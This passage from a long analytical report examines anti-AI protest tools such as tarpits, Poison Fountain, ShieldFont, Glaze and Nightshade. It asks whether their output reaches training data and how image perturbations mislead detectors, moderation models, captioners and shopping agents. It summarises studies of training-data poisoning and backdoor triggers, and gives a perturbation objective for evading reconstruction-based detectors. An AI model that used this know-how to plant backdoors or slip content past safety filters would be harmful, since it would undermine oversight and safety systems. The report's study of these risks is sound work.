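A tarpit's main purpose is to waste a crawler's time. The developer of the tarpit Nepenthes, who goes by Aaron, began planning it after Facebook's crawler had made more than 30 million requests to his website, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. He warns users that it is aggressive malware. Nepenthes slowly sends pages that link only to more of its own pages. Their text comes from a Markov generator, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tend to follow the ones before it. Short stretches of the text sound normal, but the whole makes no sense.

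Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of trap using Iocaine, a similar tool. They sent a crawler through an ordinary website and through Iocaine, whose pages matched the site's in size and number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler in such a trap stops only when it reaches a limit that its operator has set, so an operator who sets a sensible limit wastes very few resources on a tarpit.

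The nonsense text could also harm a model trained on it, but this aim is secondary and partly conflicts with the aim of wasting the operator's time. An operator who notices the trap and leaves wastes less time but also collects less nonsense.

### What the web archive kept

To find out whether any of this material gets into training data, Zhang and colleagues looked for web addresses where Reddit users said a tool was running. They found eight and downloaded every page Common Crawl had stored from them between January and June 2026. Stored pages from three of the eight addresses contained a tool's output.

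| Source | Times Common Crawl stored a page | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's homemade tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The homemade tarpit reused a small set of pages, one of them under 13 different addresses, so removing duplicates eliminates most of its output. Removing duplicates has little effect on the other two tools, which generate new content for each request or address.

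All three sources belong to the tools' own developers. Someone else had installed Poison Fountain on only one of the eight websites, and that site did not appear in Common Crawl. The researchers also found 4,353 documents from two websites run by Iocaine's developer, which they left out of the total because no Reddit post had mentioned them. A public archive can therefore pick up such material, but the figures aren't evidence that protesters have spread it widely. Even with Iocaine's documents included, the total is a tiny share of a monthly crawl, which covers billions of pages.

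*A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a few hundred documents were enough to poison language models in an Anthropic study. The 564 documents are also more than that, but the documents in the study all taught the model the same thing, whereas pages of random nonsense have almost nothing in common with each other.

Pages stored in a web archive may not reach a training set. FineWeb is a large public collection of text for training language models, made from Common Crawl's archives up to June 2025. Four of those archives, all from 2025, held a total of 53 pages from Nepenthes. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb made from two of the four, which held 36 of the pages. They found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter gave it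 a 98.5% confidence score for being English.

One page is about what the researchers expected. When they ran stored Nepenthes pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% got through, which would be 1.1 pages out of 36. This agreement is some reason to trust their other filter tests, although a single page can't confirm a rate.

### Filters that check form

For the other tests, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and generated thousands of tarpit pages. They ran both sets through copies of four public filtering systems, three for text and one for code. The table shows the share of text that got through each system.

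| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text seems to get through the filters more often than ordinary web pages, mainly because most web pages are not in English and fail the language check. Of the ordinary pages that passed that check, 33.2% got through FineWeb's filters and 46.8% got through C4's.

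One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused 97.2% of the filters' removals of Poison Fountain's text. The filters almost never removed the text for being false. Most of it imitates technical documentation, and the same rule removes genuine documentation even more often.

Small formatting details had a large effect on tarpit pages too. Of the stored pages from the blogger's homemade tarpit, 69.1% passed FineWeb's filters. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the page format and filled it with their own nonsense text, and 91.9% of those pages passed. When they removed the punctuation at the end of each paragraph, the share fell to 16.4%.

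Of the code from Poison Fountain, 93.6% passed a copy of the filter behind StarCoder2, a public code-writing model, compared with 95.0% of genuine code from the website GitHub. Three members of the research team checked 164 samples of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found errors in 109 of them, or 66.5%. In one, the two halves of an instruction were swapped, so the program would throw away a value when there was one and try to save it when there wasn't. The filter checks things like line length and repetition, and the code is tidy by those measures. Among the samples that passed the filter, 65.2% had errors, almost the same share as in the full set.

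StarCoder2's developers took their code from public software repositories, not from web pages. Poison Fountain's code would reach a model trained this way only if someone uploaded it to a repository. A tool called Slopinator does this automatically, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much it has uploaded. Nor did they train any models on the material. Large companies' private filters may also be better than the public ones.

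Stories about chatbots repeating planted falsehoods usually don't show that protest material has reached training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who posted a false article about tech journalists' skill at eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. No company trains and releases a model that quickly, so the chatbots must have found the article through a live web search. Live search probably also explains a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Deleting the page usually corrects this kind of error, but it would not correct a model that had trained on the page.

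### ShieldFont

ShieldFont applies an idea much like Nightshade's to text, so that people see one thing and machines collect another. The Brazilian design studio Seneda & Abrucio made it with the Copenhagen type foundry Playtype. It replaces about a quarter of the words in a web page's code with others of the same grammatical type, and a special font draws the original words on the screen. A crawler that copies the code gets grammatical sentences with different meanings.

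The studio's founders say that ShieldFont is "not an anti-AI project". They object to companies treating publication as consent, according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*. In the studio's tests, 55.8% of the altered passages no longer made the original's factual claim. The rest presumably still did, so a model could learn something true from them.

Most of the altered text would never get that far. When the studio ran it through FineWeb-Edu, a stricter filter for educational text, only about one in ten of the passages that had originally passed still did, according to TechSpot. The alteration is therefore better suited to keeping writing out of training data than to corrupting a model. Ars Technica's *The web's newest weapon against AI scrapers is a font* (2026) reports that the studio's white paper describes both aims, offering publishers a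 practical way to opt out and a way to disrupt what companies collect when they ignore that choice.

A developer can get around ShieldFont by taking a screenshot of the page and having software read the words from it. The font can also mislead blind people, because their screen readers work from the page's code and read the wrong words aloud. ShieldFont has a feature, still in testing, that gives screen readers the real text.

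### No count for images

No one has published a comparable count of cloaked or poisoned images in any training set. Zhang and colleagues did not trace images because they would need separate filters, and because other researchers had already studied how well cloaks survive cleaning. Altering images is the most popular form of protest, but there is less evidence about where the altered images end up than there is for material from any other form.

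The LAION list of images was finished before Glaze came out, so a model trained on pictures downloaded from it at that time was not trained on any Glaze cloaks. Newer collections could contain many, but the large developers keep theirs private.

A researcher with a recent collection could run a detector like LightShed over it, but false alarms would be a problem. Although LightShed flagged no clean pictures in its own tests, a rate of even one in 10,000 would produce 60,000 false alarms in a collection of 600 million. That could easily be more than the number of altered pictures, so someone would have to check the flagged pictures another way.

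### A rough estimate of supply and dose

Without a count, it is still possible to estimate roughly whether artists could have posted enough Nightshade pictures to corrupt one concept. The example here is "dragon" in a collection the size of LAION-Aesthetic, for which the 2% rate from the Nightshade experiments implies a dose of about 12,500 pictures. The supply is

downloads × share of downloads that lead to use × pictures per user × share that reaches the collection × share that poisons "dragon" in the same way

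Only the first number in this formula, Nightshade's 250,000 downloads in its first five days, was measured. The others are guesses, each with a wide range. The last column shows how many useful pictures reach the collection if one guess changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Guess | Low | Middle | High | Poisoned dragons, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads that lead to use | 2% | 10% | 40% | 50 to 1,000 |
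| Pictures each user posts | 5 | 20 | 100 | 63 to 1,250 |
| Pictures that reach the collection with the poison intact | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50 to 1,000 |
| Pictures that turn "dragon" into the same wrong thing | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 25 to 2,500 |

With all the middle values, 25,000 people post 500,000 poisoned pictures. Of these, 25,000 reach the collection and 250 poison "dragon" in the same way, which is one-fiftieth of the dose. The low values together give less than one picture, and the high values give 200,000, or 16 times the dose. This range is too wide to show whether poisoning has worked, but the estimate does show what success would depend on.

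Coordination would raise the middle estimate the most. If every download led to use, the estimate would rise only to 2,500, and if every posted picture reached the collection intact, it would rise to 5,000. If half of all the poisoned pictures turned dragons into the same wrong thing, it would reach 12,500 without new users or better software. That would require half of everything these artists posted to be pictures of dragons, a large change for people who mostly post their ordinary work.

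The later download counts combine Nightshade with Glaze, but Nightshade's share could by now be around two million. That would be eight times the earlier count and would give 2,000 poisoned pictures of dragons, still less than a sixth of the dose. The much larger number of Glazed pictures would add little, because Glaze targets style.

The laboratory result in which 100 pictures were enough doesn't change this much. It came from an update with only 100,000 new pictures, and a smaller set also contains fewer poisoned ones. In the middle estimate, Nightshade pictures make up about 0.004% of the collection, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain about four, probably none of them of dragons.

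Poisoned pictures can make up a larger share of the training data if the developer's sample isn't random. Suppose a company updates its model with recent work from one illustration website, where a few per cent of the new dragon pictures carry the same poison. By the 2% rule, that would be enough to corrupt the word "dragon", even if the number of poisoned pictures on the web stayed the same. A rare subject also takes far fewer poisoned pictures to corrupt. If a collection has 5,000 pictures related to a minor cartoon character, about 100 poisoned ones could corrupt the character's name, and a few dozen fans who agreed on a target could make those in a weekend.

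## What altered images do to detectors, moderation and captioning

A single cloaked drawing can mislead a model that is already in use, because the model analyses pictures one at a time. This can happen if the drawing's perturbation, which the artist's software computed against one encoder, also misleads the model's own encoder. By contrast, hundreds of artists might have to agree on a target before their poisoned images made a large generator draw dragons wrongly.

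### When a perturbation carries over

Perturbations transfer between encoders because developers train them on similar pictures, and many systems use one of a few public encoders, such as CLIP, or a close relative. A change that moves a picture towards "cat" in one encoder therefore often moves it some way towards "cat" in another. If the second encoder responds to different details, the change may have no effect.

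*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pictures perturbed to mislead one detector of AI-generated images also mislead others, using seven detectors. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random AI image as more likely to be AI than a random real one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it always ranks the two wrongly. Perturbations computed against one CLIP-based detector lowered another CLIP-based detector's score from about 0.95 to 0.08. A detector built on a convolutional network, an older design, still scored 0.94 on the same pictures.

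An attacker who doesn't know a detector's design can still fool it by computing the perturbation against many other models at once. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of seven detectors with perturbations computed against the other six, and the target's score fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, whatever its design. Saving the pictures as ordinary JPEGs weakened the effect on CLIP-based detectors. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the drop in their scores shrank from between 75% and 94% to between 21% and 49%. Many websites compress uploads, so an altered picture copied from one may have lost some of its effect.

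Perturbations of this kind also mislead large commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a method about ten years old to compute perturbations against several public CLIP models. The altered images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, with success rates from 22% to 100% depending on the model and task.

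The researchers designed all of these perturbations to mislead the kind of system they tested. Glaze and Nightshade instead target an image generator's encoder, and Nightshade's perturbations hardly affect CLIP, which mostly records what a caption would mention. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* reports a similar finding from inside a model that removes cloaks, where Glazed and Nightshaded pictures still grouped by what they showed, with smaller groupings by the tool that had altered them. That model is built to find perturbations, so it is only a rough guide to how a captioning model would respond.

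These results suggest that artists' cloaks should disrupt systems that examine fine detail, such as AI-image detectors, more than systems that name what is in a picture. The evidence on detectors is much better than that on other systems.

### The 2024 test with Glaze

By 2024, artists were complaining online that detectors labelled their Glazed drawings as AI-generated. Others said that Glaze could make AI images pass as human work. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) tested both claims, and seems to be the only published study to have done so. The team included Zhao, Zheng and Shan, who helped develop Glaze.

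The researchers collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, including anime, watercolour and photography. They used captions of these works to generate 350 images with five generators, then ran all the works and generated images through WebGlaze and submitted the results to three commercial detectors, Hive, Optic and Illuminarty. They had also tried two research detectors, but these did little better than guessing even on unaltered images.

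Hive was by far the best detector. On unaltered images, it missed 3.2% of the AI images and never flagged a human work as AI. On images altered with Glaze at high intensity, it missed 32.4% of the AI images and flagged 3.2% of the human works. Optic's misses rose from 1.2% to 42.0%, and its false alarms from 24.5% to 33.6%. Illuminarty was of little use even on unaltered images, where it flagged 67.4% of human art as AI.

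The researchers also tried other alterations on the AI images. The table shows the share that each detector still caught.

| Alteration | Hive | Optic | Illuminarty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 91.9% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| Random noise | 88.7% | 52.6% | 61.4% |
| Perturbation computed against CLIP | 93.0% | 80.4% | 94.3% |
| Glaze, medium | 69.7% | 62.6% | 89.8% |
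| Glaze, high | 67.6% | 58.0% | 89.2% |

Random noise hurt Optic and Illuminarty more than Glaze did, so Glaze may have affected them partly by acting as noise. Hive handled noise fairly well, so something more specific about Glaze must have affected it. The perturbation designed to mislead CLIP barely affected Hive, but it was also weak, with a visible difference of 0.03 on the LPIPS scale, compared with 0.05 in the original Glaze experiments.

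An artist who Glazes a drawing risks only one of Hive's two errors, a false alarm that labels the drawing as AI-generated. The much larger rise in misses happens when someone Glazes an AI image, which few artists have any reason to do.

False alarms can still matter to artists, because some portfolio sites and competitions ban AI images. Suppose a site checks 10,000 Glazed pictures, 500 of them AI-generated. At Hive's rates, it would catch about 338 of the AI images and wrongly flag about 307 of the 9,500 human works, so almost half of the flagged pictures would be human work. However, the 3.2% false alarm rate is based on only about nine wrongly flagged pictures, and the true rate could easily be half as high or twice as high.

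Thirteen artists who used Glaze and had experience spotting AI images judged pictures Glazed at medium intensity. They missed 9.0% of the AI images, compared with 20.6% for Hive, but wrongly flagged 23.5% of the human works as AI, compared with 4.0% for Hive. Some mistook another artist's slip, such as a window latch that didn't line up with its shadow, for a sign of AI. Using the more confident verdict from Hive and one expert gave an accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 87.1% for Hive alone and about 85% for an expert alone.

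### Why Glazed AI images passed as human

Ha and colleagues blame the detectors' training data. Few Glazed images were online, and most were probably human art, because Glaze is used by artists. Training data drawn from them would have included hardly any Glazed AI images, and a detector might even have learned to treat Glaze as a sign of human work. Hive gave much the same explanation, calling the Glazing of AI images a non-traditional use with minimal training data. Hive's detector also did worst on unaltered images from Adobe Firefly, the newest of the five generators, which fits this explanation. But nobody tested it directly, for example by training one detector with Glazed AI images and another without them.

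Some detectors have a weakness that more training data wouldn't fix, because they have no trained classifier. They run a picture through the encoder and decoder of a generator such as Stable Diffusion and label it as AI if the result is close enough to the original. This works because the encoder and decoder can reproduce the generator's own pictures more accurately than a photograph or painting.

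Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, found that small perturbations defeat this method. One version simply searches for the change η that moves the picture's features furthest from where they started:

maximize over η: ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x + η)‖

Perturbing the AI image against the encoder makes the decoder reproduce it badly, so the detector classifies it as real. With perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, three such detectors generally did no better than guessing. Perturbations computed against one generator's encoder also worked against others.

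Glaze shifts features in the same kind of encoder, but towards a chosen style. Researchers working on cloak removal have also noticed that cloaked pictures are reproduced badly after encoding and decoding. If Glaze has this effect on a detector, it should make AI images look human-made without causing the opposite error. The encoder and decoder already reproduce paintings badly, so Glaze would only make a painting look more human-made. Hive's results were close to this pattern.

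That probably doesn't explain Hive's results, though, because Hive uses a trained classifier. Illuminarty does include a reconstruction method, but Glaze affected it the least of the three commercial detectors. Demchenko and colleagues didn't test Glaze, so its effect on the detectors they studied is unknown. The experiment would be easy to run, since Glaze is free and their code is public.

Perturbations can also make a detector label real images as AI-generated. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested Hive with perturbations meant to make AI images look real and real images look AI-generated. In one of their two collections, doubling the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered Hive's accuracy on real images from 82.0% to 69.4%, but raised it on AI images from 72.0% to 82.0%. They suggest that strong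 noise can resemble the traces a generator leaves. Artists complain about real images being labelled as AI-generated, although Glaze rarely caused this error in the 2024 test.

### Detectors since 2024

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Glaze test on the detectors of 2025 and 2026, so it isn't clear whether they still have this weakness. They may not, because a company can run Glaze on a few thousand AI images and add them to its training data. Hive also changes quickly. Ha and colleagues found that between April and June 2024 it got better at resisting another trick, in which someone blends a photograph of a white wall into an AI image.

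A company could also check images for cloaks first, since LightShed recognized nearly all Nightshade images. It would then have to remove the cloak or have a person review the image, because a cloak shows only that someone ran the cloaking program. In 2024 a cloak was fair evidence that a human had made the image, but it stops being evidence once people routinely apply Glaze to AI images.

Developers of new detectors mostly test them on more ordinary damage. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), for instance, tests robustness with JPEG compression and blur. A detector can pass such a test and still fail on computed perturbations. Eddoubi and colleagues tested five recent detectors that they had not used to make their perturbed images. At a perturbation strength of 16/255, the scores of three fell by 20% to 25%, while the other two dropped from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34. In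 a small test of commercial services with 50 AI images, Sightengine's accuracy fell from 66% to zero and Hive's from 60% to 44%.

Those perturbations were stronger and better aimed than a cloak, so a detector that fails on them may still work on images cloaked with Glaze. A defence against them would probably help with cloaks too. Mavali and colleagues replaced the encoder in one CLIP-based detector with one trained to resist perturbations. The detector's score under their strongest attack rose from almost zero to 0.72, but its score on unaltered pictures fell from 0.91 to 0.84. A company that checks mostly unaltered pictures might not accept that drop.

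### Content moderation

Moderation systems look for content such as nudity, gore and weapons, and many now use a general vision-language model. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025) fine-tuned one to determine whether a picture breaks a written policy supplied with it. The model gives a probability, and each website sets its own threshold for removing a picture. A perturbation that shifts the probability slightly can therefore change the outcome for a borderline picture but not an obvious one.

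The published evaluation of *ShieldGemma 2* includes no cloaked images. The team trained the model on what it calls adversarial data, but this consisted of unaltered pictures generated from prompts that an earlier model had misjudged. A simple test would be to apply Glaze and Nightshade to a standard set of moderation images and count how many of the model's verdicts change.

Any errors caused by cloaking would add to a fairly high error rate. On the team's own test images, the model found 90.4% of those that broke the policy on violence, but about a fifth of the images it flagged were harmless. If cloaking raised the false alarm rate by three percentage points, as it did for Hive, a website would hardly notice, but artists might, because those who paint nudes, wounds or battle scenes already risk having their work removed. Cloaking might also make the model miss a painting of a massacre,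 which could then reach viewers who had chosen not to see gore. Someone who wants to get forbidden pictures past a filter has little use for Glaze, because Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that perturbations designed for that purpose often work.

### Matching known images and reading watermarks

Neither the original evaluations of Glaze and Nightshade nor the 2024 detector study covers matching known abuse images or reading watermarks. How the systems that do this work still gives some idea of the risk.

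Services commonly look for known images of child abuse by comparing fingerprints called perceptual hashes. An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if one pixel does, but a perceptual hash should stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. It therefore has to ignore most fine detail, which is where much of a cloak lies. An artist's new drawing isn't on any list of abuse images, so a cloak can't hide a match. It could only cause a false one, and a cloaked drawing is probably about as unlikely as any other to resemble a listed image by chance. Artists have more reason to worry about how cloaks affect services that search the web for copies of their work. If a cloak did change the hash, a search with the clean original might miss a stolen copy of the cloaked version.

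Provenance watermarks are hidden marks that developers put into generated images so that software can recognize the images later. In one method that Ha and colleagues describe, the developer changes the noise from which the generator starts, and the mark survives some later alterations. Human drawings don't have these marks, so an artist who cloaks a drawing doesn't weaken this safeguard. If someone Glazed a watermarked AI image and the mark didn't survive, a website would have to rely on a detector like Hive, which Glaze also weakens, so both safeguards could fail. Tools that remove cloaks are probably a bigger threat to watermarks than cloaks are, because they have already removed several kinds of watermark.

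### Descriptions for blind users

Blind people often rely on alt text, a description attached to a picture that a screen reader reads aloud. When nobody has written one, some services generate it with a captioning model. If a cloak misled that model, it might describe a cow in a field as a handbag, and a blind reader would have no easy way to notice the mistake.

The poisoning experiments suggest indirectly that captioning models seldom misdescribe images altered with Nightshade. Its poison relies on correct captions and still worked after Shan and colleagues had a captioning model rewrite them, so the model must have described most of the altered images correctly. Captioning models do make such mistakes when someone designs the perturbation to fool them, as in the adversarial mislabelling experiments, but Nightshade has a different target. Glaze may be more likely to make a model name the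 wrong style, which is usually a smaller problem for someone reading the caption than the wrong object.

Artists can largely avoid the risk by writing the description themselves. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells them to put the word for the picture's main subject in the alt text, in a caption or somewhere nearby, because this strengthens the poison. For a picture of a girl in a forest, it recommends just "girl" as the tag. That word alone would be a poor description, but an artist can include it in a full sentence. The American Foundation for the Blind gives similar advice for its own reasons. Its page on alt text asks for human-written descriptions first, with AI only making suggestions.

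### Agents that look at web pages

An AI agent that shops or does research for someone may act on a picture that its user never sees. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered the photograph of one of three luxury watches to steer an AI assistant's choice. When they asked which watch to buy, the assistant recommended that one, explaining that it looked more premium. They didn't use Glaze or Nightshade, which aren't designed to do this.

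An artist's cloak is most likely to make an agent mistake a picture's style. An agent shopping for a watercolour might pass over a Glazed one because its model classified the picture as Cubist, and the artist would lose the sale without learning why. Nightshade could make a model mistake the subject, but the captioning result suggests that most models would still recognize it. The title and description on the page would also usually correct the agent.

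The stakes would be higher if people used these tools on pictures other than art. If a manufacturer poisoned its product photographs to keep them out of training data, a shopping agent might mistake a child's car seat for something else. A shop could check for this before posting the photographs by giving the clean and altered versions to a few common models and comparing the answers.

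## What poisoned training data could do to safety systems

If a content filter learned something false from altered pictures in its training data, it would misjudge ordinary pictures too, and cleaning each upload wouldn't help. No one seems to have reported protest material damaging a safety system this way, and several things would have to go wrong together for it to happen.

### Five conditions

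Protest material can weaken a system on which people's safety depends only if all of these are true:

1. The developer trained the system on data from the web, or built it on a model that someone else trained on such data.
2. The altered material got through the filters, and resizing, compression or rewriting didn't destroy its effect.
3. There was enough of it to outweigh the clean examples of the same subject.
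4. The model's false lesson affects the safety task, and not just some other use of the model.
5. The developer's tests didn't reveal the problem.

If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all five would be true about 3% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because an alteration subtle enough to pass a filter may also be hard to notice in a test.

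Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted on other people's web pages would be collected and pass filtering. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large sample and, in stored copies of those pages, replaced the comments with their own text. Software that extracts text from web pages kept the replacement text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed a public set of filters. Multiplied together, these figures give about 0.13%, or one page in 750. Text in online advertisements had almost no chance of being collected, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

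Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the effect of crude poisons such as gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Plausible lies are therefore more likely to reach a model than the nonsense that tarpits produce.

### How little designed poison it takes

Someone who designs poison for a particular effect may need very little of it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 of LAION's 400 million captioned pictures, or 0.00025%, on their own computers, then trained a version of CLIP on the result. They wanted Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which relies on CLIP, to flag one picture of their choice as unsafe, and this worked in over 90% of attempts. They also looked for signs that anyone had already tampered with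 two public collections by buying expired web domains, and found none.

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) poisoned a vision-language model during fine-tuning. Fifty altered pictures, added to 3,500 ordinary examples, made the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden more than 95% of the time. In another test, 50 altered pictures made it mistake a car's check-engine light for the low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. The poison was generally weaker when the researchers computed it with a different model from the one they attacked, as artists usually do.

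Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, but 100 were not. The attack worked on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack.

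In all three studies, the researchers designed the data to produce a chosen effect in the kind of model they tested. Glaze and Nightshade target image generators, and artists who use them don't choose what a content filter will learn.

The phrase in the 250 documents that set off the gibberish was presumably very rare elsewhere in the training data, so hardly any clean text taught the model to respond to it normally. In contrast, hundreds of thousands of clean pictures of dragons counteract the poisoned ones. This is probably why Nightshade needed more poisoned pictures as the number of clean ones grew, while the number of poisoned documents needed for the trigger phrase stayed about the same.

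Adding clean data can make designed poison more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning examples that make a model answer in German when a prompt contains the name Michael. For one model, the share of German answers rose from zero with no clean data to 98.7% with the most clean data. Nothing suggests that ordinary protest material behaves like this, but a developer can't assume that clean data will make every poison harmless.

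Protest material without a shared target is more like general contamination, whose effect depends on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text for several language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

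Here ε is the corrupted share of the text and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. A tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage if a is 1, and almost a third if a is 0.5. The fitted values of a weren't whole numbers, and the researchers' own theory gives values below 2, whereas a simple theory predicts 2, which would make small amounts of poison nearly harmless. However, the researchers used larger shares of poison than targeted attacks require.

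### Filters built on general encoders

Many image filters use a general encoder such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions from the web. According to the survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), a poisoned CLIP also compromises other tasks that rely on it. Poisoned pictures on the web could therefore affect a safety system through its encoder, and a Nightshade picture would probably pass the usual checks along the way.

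It is much less clear that the picture would then do any harm. A generator trained on Nightshade's altered cars draws cows when someone asks for cars. A model that recognizes pictures would learn the reverse mistake and call cows cars, but only if its own encoder also processed the altered car as a cow, and Nightshade's perturbations hardly affect CLIP. A filter that looks for guns is also unlikely to suffer from poisoned pictures of dragons, although poison can spread to closely related subjects.

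Altered pictures might even make the encoder more reliable. Developers sometimes train models on perturbed pictures with correct labels to teach them to ignore perturbations. A Nightshade picture of a car with the caption "car" is much like these examples. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained to resist perturbations can also be better at judging how alike two pictures look. Its tests include finding pictures of guns among pictures of everyday objects and animals.

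The parts of the model that the developer trains may determine whether such a picture teaches it a mistake or makes it more robust. Shadowcast kept the encoder fixed, as developers often do when they fine-tune a vision-language model. The rest of the model received the features of one thing with the name of another, and learned the mistake. If the developer also trains the encoder, it may learn to tell an altered car from a real cow. This should be possible, since LightShed could recognize Nightshade images almost perfectly. But the benefit would probably be small, because an artist's picture never changes, while a developer who deliberately trains a model to be robust keeps computing new perturbations against its current weaknesses.

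### Moderation models

A vision-language model used for moderation is usually trained in two stages. The developer first trains it on a huge mixture of data, much of it from the web, of which protest pictures are probably a tiny share. Someone then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of pictures labeled by whether they break the rules. A few altered pictures matter more at this stage. In Shadowcast, 50 altered pictures made up about 1.4% of the training set.

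An art website that fine-tuned a moderation model on its users' uploads could easily have a larger share of cloaked pictures than that. The cloaks wouldn't share a designed target, but they could still teach the model a bad shortcut. Suppose 5% of the uploads are Glazed, and moderators have removed almost none of those because most people who use Glaze are illustrators who follow the rules. The model might learn that traces of Glaze mean a picture is acceptable. Someone could then Glaze a forbidden picture to improve its chances of staying up.

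No one has shown that this happens, but it may be the most likely way for ordinary cloaking to weaken a safety system, because it requires no coordination or particular target, only that the model can detect the cloak. Ha and colleagues suggested that a similar shortcut might explain Hive's errors. A website could test for the shortcut by Glazing a few hundred pictures known to break its rules and checking whether the model still flags them.

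Models seem to pick up false associations by accident. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a suspected case in Conceptual Captions, a public collection of about three million captioned pictures. The researchers believe a picture of a birthday cake became an unintended trigger, a pattern that sets off a false response. They found signs of it in their own CLIP model and in one released by the open project OpenCLIP.

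Some newer protective tools target vision-language models directly. *DP^2-VL* (2026) presents one that protects private photographs by shifting their features in the model's vision encoder, so that a model fine-tuned on them learns the wrong things. Blurring and JPEG compression only partly reversed the shift, and DiffPure reversed more of it. If artists adopted a tool like this, their pictures would be more likely than Glazed ones to affect moderation models, because the perturbation wouldn't have to transfer from an image generator.

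### Driving models

Companies that build self-driving cars train them mainly on recordings from their own vehicles, and those recordings don't include pictures from artists' websites. Protest images could still reach a driving model indirectly if the company started from a general encoder or vision-language model trained on them. Training on the company's own road scenes would then probably weaken any poison. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour, but the speed depended on how they had planted it.

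The poison would also have to target something that matters on the road, such as traffic lights or pedestrians. Models learn about these from an enormous number of ordinary photographs, and few artists have reason to post altered pictures of them. Companies also test driving models in simulation and on real roads. Driving models therefore seem much less exposed to poisoned training data than filters or moderation models.

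### Coding models

Coding models learn from huge amounts of public code, and the usual filters do little to remove faulty code, as the tests with Poison Fountain's output showed. Zhang and colleagues also ran public filters on three published poisoned datasets that other researchers had already shown to be effective against models. Poisoned and clean versions passed at similar rates, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points.

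If a coding model does learn from faulty code, it gets worse at its main task, and its code may end up in software that controls machines or protects data. But Poison Fountain's errors don't consistently train a model to make one particular mistake. Of the code samples that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, 57.9% misused a real programming function, 56.7% had broken logic, and many had both problems.

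Making a model worse overall probably requires poisoning a large share of its training data. *Train in Vain* (2026) tests a tool meant to help owners of code collections spoil their code for training while keeping it usable. Fine-tuned models became clearly worse when poisoned code made up 10% of the data. Rival methods generally had little effect unless all of the data was altered, and some models trained on code altered by these methods did better than models trained on clean code. The owner of a collection can easily poison a tenth of it, but a protest group would find it very hard to poison a tenth of all public code.

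A developer can also check code by running it. Checking only that a program follows the rules of its language isn't enough, because 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code does. Tests of what the program does should catch more errors, but they take more computing, and much public code has no tests.

### What testing can miss

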